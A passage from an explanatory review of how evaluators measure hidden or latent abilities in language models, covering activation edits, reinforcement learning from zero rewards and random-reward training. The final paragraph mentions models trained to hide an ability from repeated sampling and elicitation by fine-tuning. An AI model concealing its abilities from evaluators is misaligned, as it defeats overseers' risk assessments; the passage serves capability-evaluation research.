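Some of the paper's evidence doesn't depend on a classifier. The researchers asked each model whether a proposed answer was correct, and used the probability of "correct" as a score. This score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probability of writing the answer did, for every model and kind of question. So the models can recognise some facts better than they can recall them.

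Recognizing the right answer is a different ability from producing it. Someone with a complete list of record labels could use the classifier to look for the right one, but without a list they would need the model to produce it. The classifier's result is good evidence that the models contain information about some of these answers, but it doesn't show that any prompt or further training would make the models write them.

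### Questions that six samples missed

In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) changed models' activations. They tested four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (multiple choice). They first drew six samples per question at T = 0.7 and top-p = 0.9. Depending on the model and test, all six were wrong on 5% to 44% of the questions.

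They then ran each model six more times with greedy decoding. One run was unmodified. In the other five, they replaced the activations at the prompt's last token, in the network's 26th layer, with values such as zeros, random numbers or the original activations in shuffled order. Together, the six runs solved 10% to 29% of the questions that sampling had missed, while the unmodified run alone solved at most 9%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that sampling has a persistent blind spot, and that many supposedly hard questions are just ones that sampling fails to solve.

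Six failures are weak evidence of a blind spot, because they allow a success rate of up to 39%. A question with a success rate of 10% would survive six samples 53% of the time, and the next six would solve it 47% of the time. The fair comparison is therefore with more ordinary samples. The paper gives results for up to nine samples per question, although its main argument doesn't use them in this way. For GSM8K, they show:

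| Model | Missed by six samples | Solved by two more samples | Solved by greedy decoding and two edited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 58 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83 | 8 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51 | 9 | 7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 54 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 246 | 28 | 32 |

Two ordinary samples solved nearly as many questions as three deterministic runs. With Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU-Pro, three more samples solved 70 of the 336 missed questions, while greedy decoding and two edited runs solved 66. So it seems that any further attempts would have recovered most of what the edited runs did.

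Zhou and colleagues made a direct comparison with the same number of runs by replacing one ordinary sample with one edited run, always using the same kind of edit. On average, this solved 1.66 more questions out of 1,000. That may be a real advantage, but it's far smaller than the figure of 10% to 29% of missed questions suggests. They also argue that different edits solved largely different questions. Independent samples would do the same on questions with low success rates, so this doesn't show that the edits solve a special set of questions.

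Guessing affects the results too. The highest recovery rates, 25% to 29%, are all from MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. Six random guesses among ten options would include the right one 47% of the time. The paper also presents as recovered a mathematics question whose answer key gives $20 as the difference between two hourly wages that are both between $10 and $13. Two edited runs matched the key, but they can't have reached that answer by sound reasoning.

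The sampling settings may have caused some of the failures. In a check on one model, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.3 raised the number of questions missed by four samples from 67 to 82. Truncation at top-p 0.9 could also have removed tokens that a correct answer needed. The experiment is a good reason to distrust a zero from six samples, but it doesn't show that a few hundred samples without truncation would still contain no correct answers, because it didn't include that many.

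### Learning a task from zero successes

Two studies tried to teach models tasks that they had never solved in their samples, using reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used a puzzle game in which the model writes a program to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented the programming language, so the model couldn't have seen solutions in its training data. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colours. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters had a pass@128 of zero on the 100 test puzzles.

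*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* used the path-finding task described earlier. The model receives a list of connections in a network with ten branches, each ten points long, and has to write the path from the centre to the end of one branch. The results were:

| Task | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting robots | Reward only for a program that passes every test case | No progress |
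| Sorting robots | Reward for the share of test cases passed | Fully correct programs stayed below 0.01% |
| Sorting robots | Reward for the share of test cases, then only for full success | Nearly 100% |
| Sorting robots | Easier puzzles about colour patterns first | Nearly all solved |
| Sorting robots | Easier puzzles that treat colours as binary numbers first | Low success |
| Path-finding | Four reinforcement learning methods, on the hard task only | No progress |
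| Path-finding | Equal mix with networks of five branches, five points long | About 85% |
| Path-finding | Equal mix with two branches, or with branches two points long | Hard task not learned |

In Sun and colleagues' successful run, rewarding partial success made fully correct programs just common enough to reinforce. After the switch to the strict reward, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct for about 450 training steps, and then the rate rose abruptly. An evaluator who stopped after 400 steps would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task.

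Three of the four methods that failed on path-finding were designed for situations where success is rare. Two of them reward individual steps. They score a step by completing the answer many times from just before it and just after it, then comparing the success rates. If every completion fails, both rates are zero and the step gets no reward. Test cases avoid this problem because a program can pass some without passing all of them.

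The researchers also tried judging steps with a stronger model that could already solve the hard task. This produced non-zero rewards for about half the steps, but the model under training still failed and often ended up repeating the same words. They suspect the two models were too different for the rewards to help.

Easier examples worked only when they required the same method as the hard ones. After practice on networks with two branches, the model often explored only two of the ten branches before answering. When the practice branches were only two points long, it learned to look up a single connection. Partial rewards were also not enough on a harder family of robot puzzles, where Sun and colleagues' model never wrote a fully correct program even when rewarded for passing some of the tests.

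If the Qwen3 model wrote 128 programs for each of the 100 test puzzles and none succeeded, its average success rate before training could still have been as high as 0.023%. Each training step used 768 programs, so a rate just below that limit would have produced about one success every six steps. Training with the strict reward failed, which is better evidence that successes were rarer than this.

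### Did training reveal the ability or create it?

Sun and colleagues present their result as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model a procedure it couldn't carry out before. The opposing view in the base-model dispute is that it only makes existing abilities more reliable. The strict reward and the test cases supplied information about correct programs over hundreds of thousands of attempts, so the final score is weak evidence of what the model could do at the start. The model probably built the new procedure from programming skills it already had, so training may have partly revealed an ability and partly created one.

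Mao and colleagues reduced the information training supplies by assigning rewards at random. They took two checkpoints of an OLMo model, one from the end of general training and one from slightly later, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had generated the answers, its accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 2.5% to at most 9.5%. The later checkpoint started at 13.5% and reached 80.0% in its best run. Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are correct, and both checkpoints trained on the same examples, so the difference must come from what the later checkpoint had already learned.

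The 80% comes from the best of 16 runs, and identifying that run requires the correct answers. The average gain was only 4.5 percentage points. In another experiment that supports the same explanation, the researchers trained a still later checkpoint with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. When the prompt also included instructions to solve a maths problem, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instructions, it never exceeded 23%. But all these checkpoints could already solve some problems, so the method has not yet revealed an ability where the starting success rate was zero.

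For isolated facts, an evaluator can separate the two explanations by training the model on some facts and testing it on others. Learning the code for one disease doesn't reveal the code for another, unless the codes follow a pattern. If the model trains on half the facts and then answers correctly on the other half at a rate above the chance floor, it must have learned those facts earlier. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's 22 newly correct gene terms are evidence of this kind, although their study had no control.

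This doesn't work for procedures, because a model can learn a method from the training puzzles and apply it to new ones. The evaluator can instead give the untrained control the same further training. If the trained model learns the task from 50 examples and the control needs 5,000, the earlier training taught the model something useful for the task, even if both models started with no correct answers in 10,000 samples. If they learn equally fast, the further training probably created the ability in both.

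A model trained to hide an ability may show no sign of it under repeated sampling, so evaluators also try to bring it out with fine-tuning (further training on examples). These results also need to be compared with a control, because enough fine-tuning could teach the task to a model that never had the ability. For a risk assessment, the number of examples and amount of computing needed are worth reporting whether fine-tuning revealed the ability or taught it, because an attacker with access to the model's weights could do the same training.
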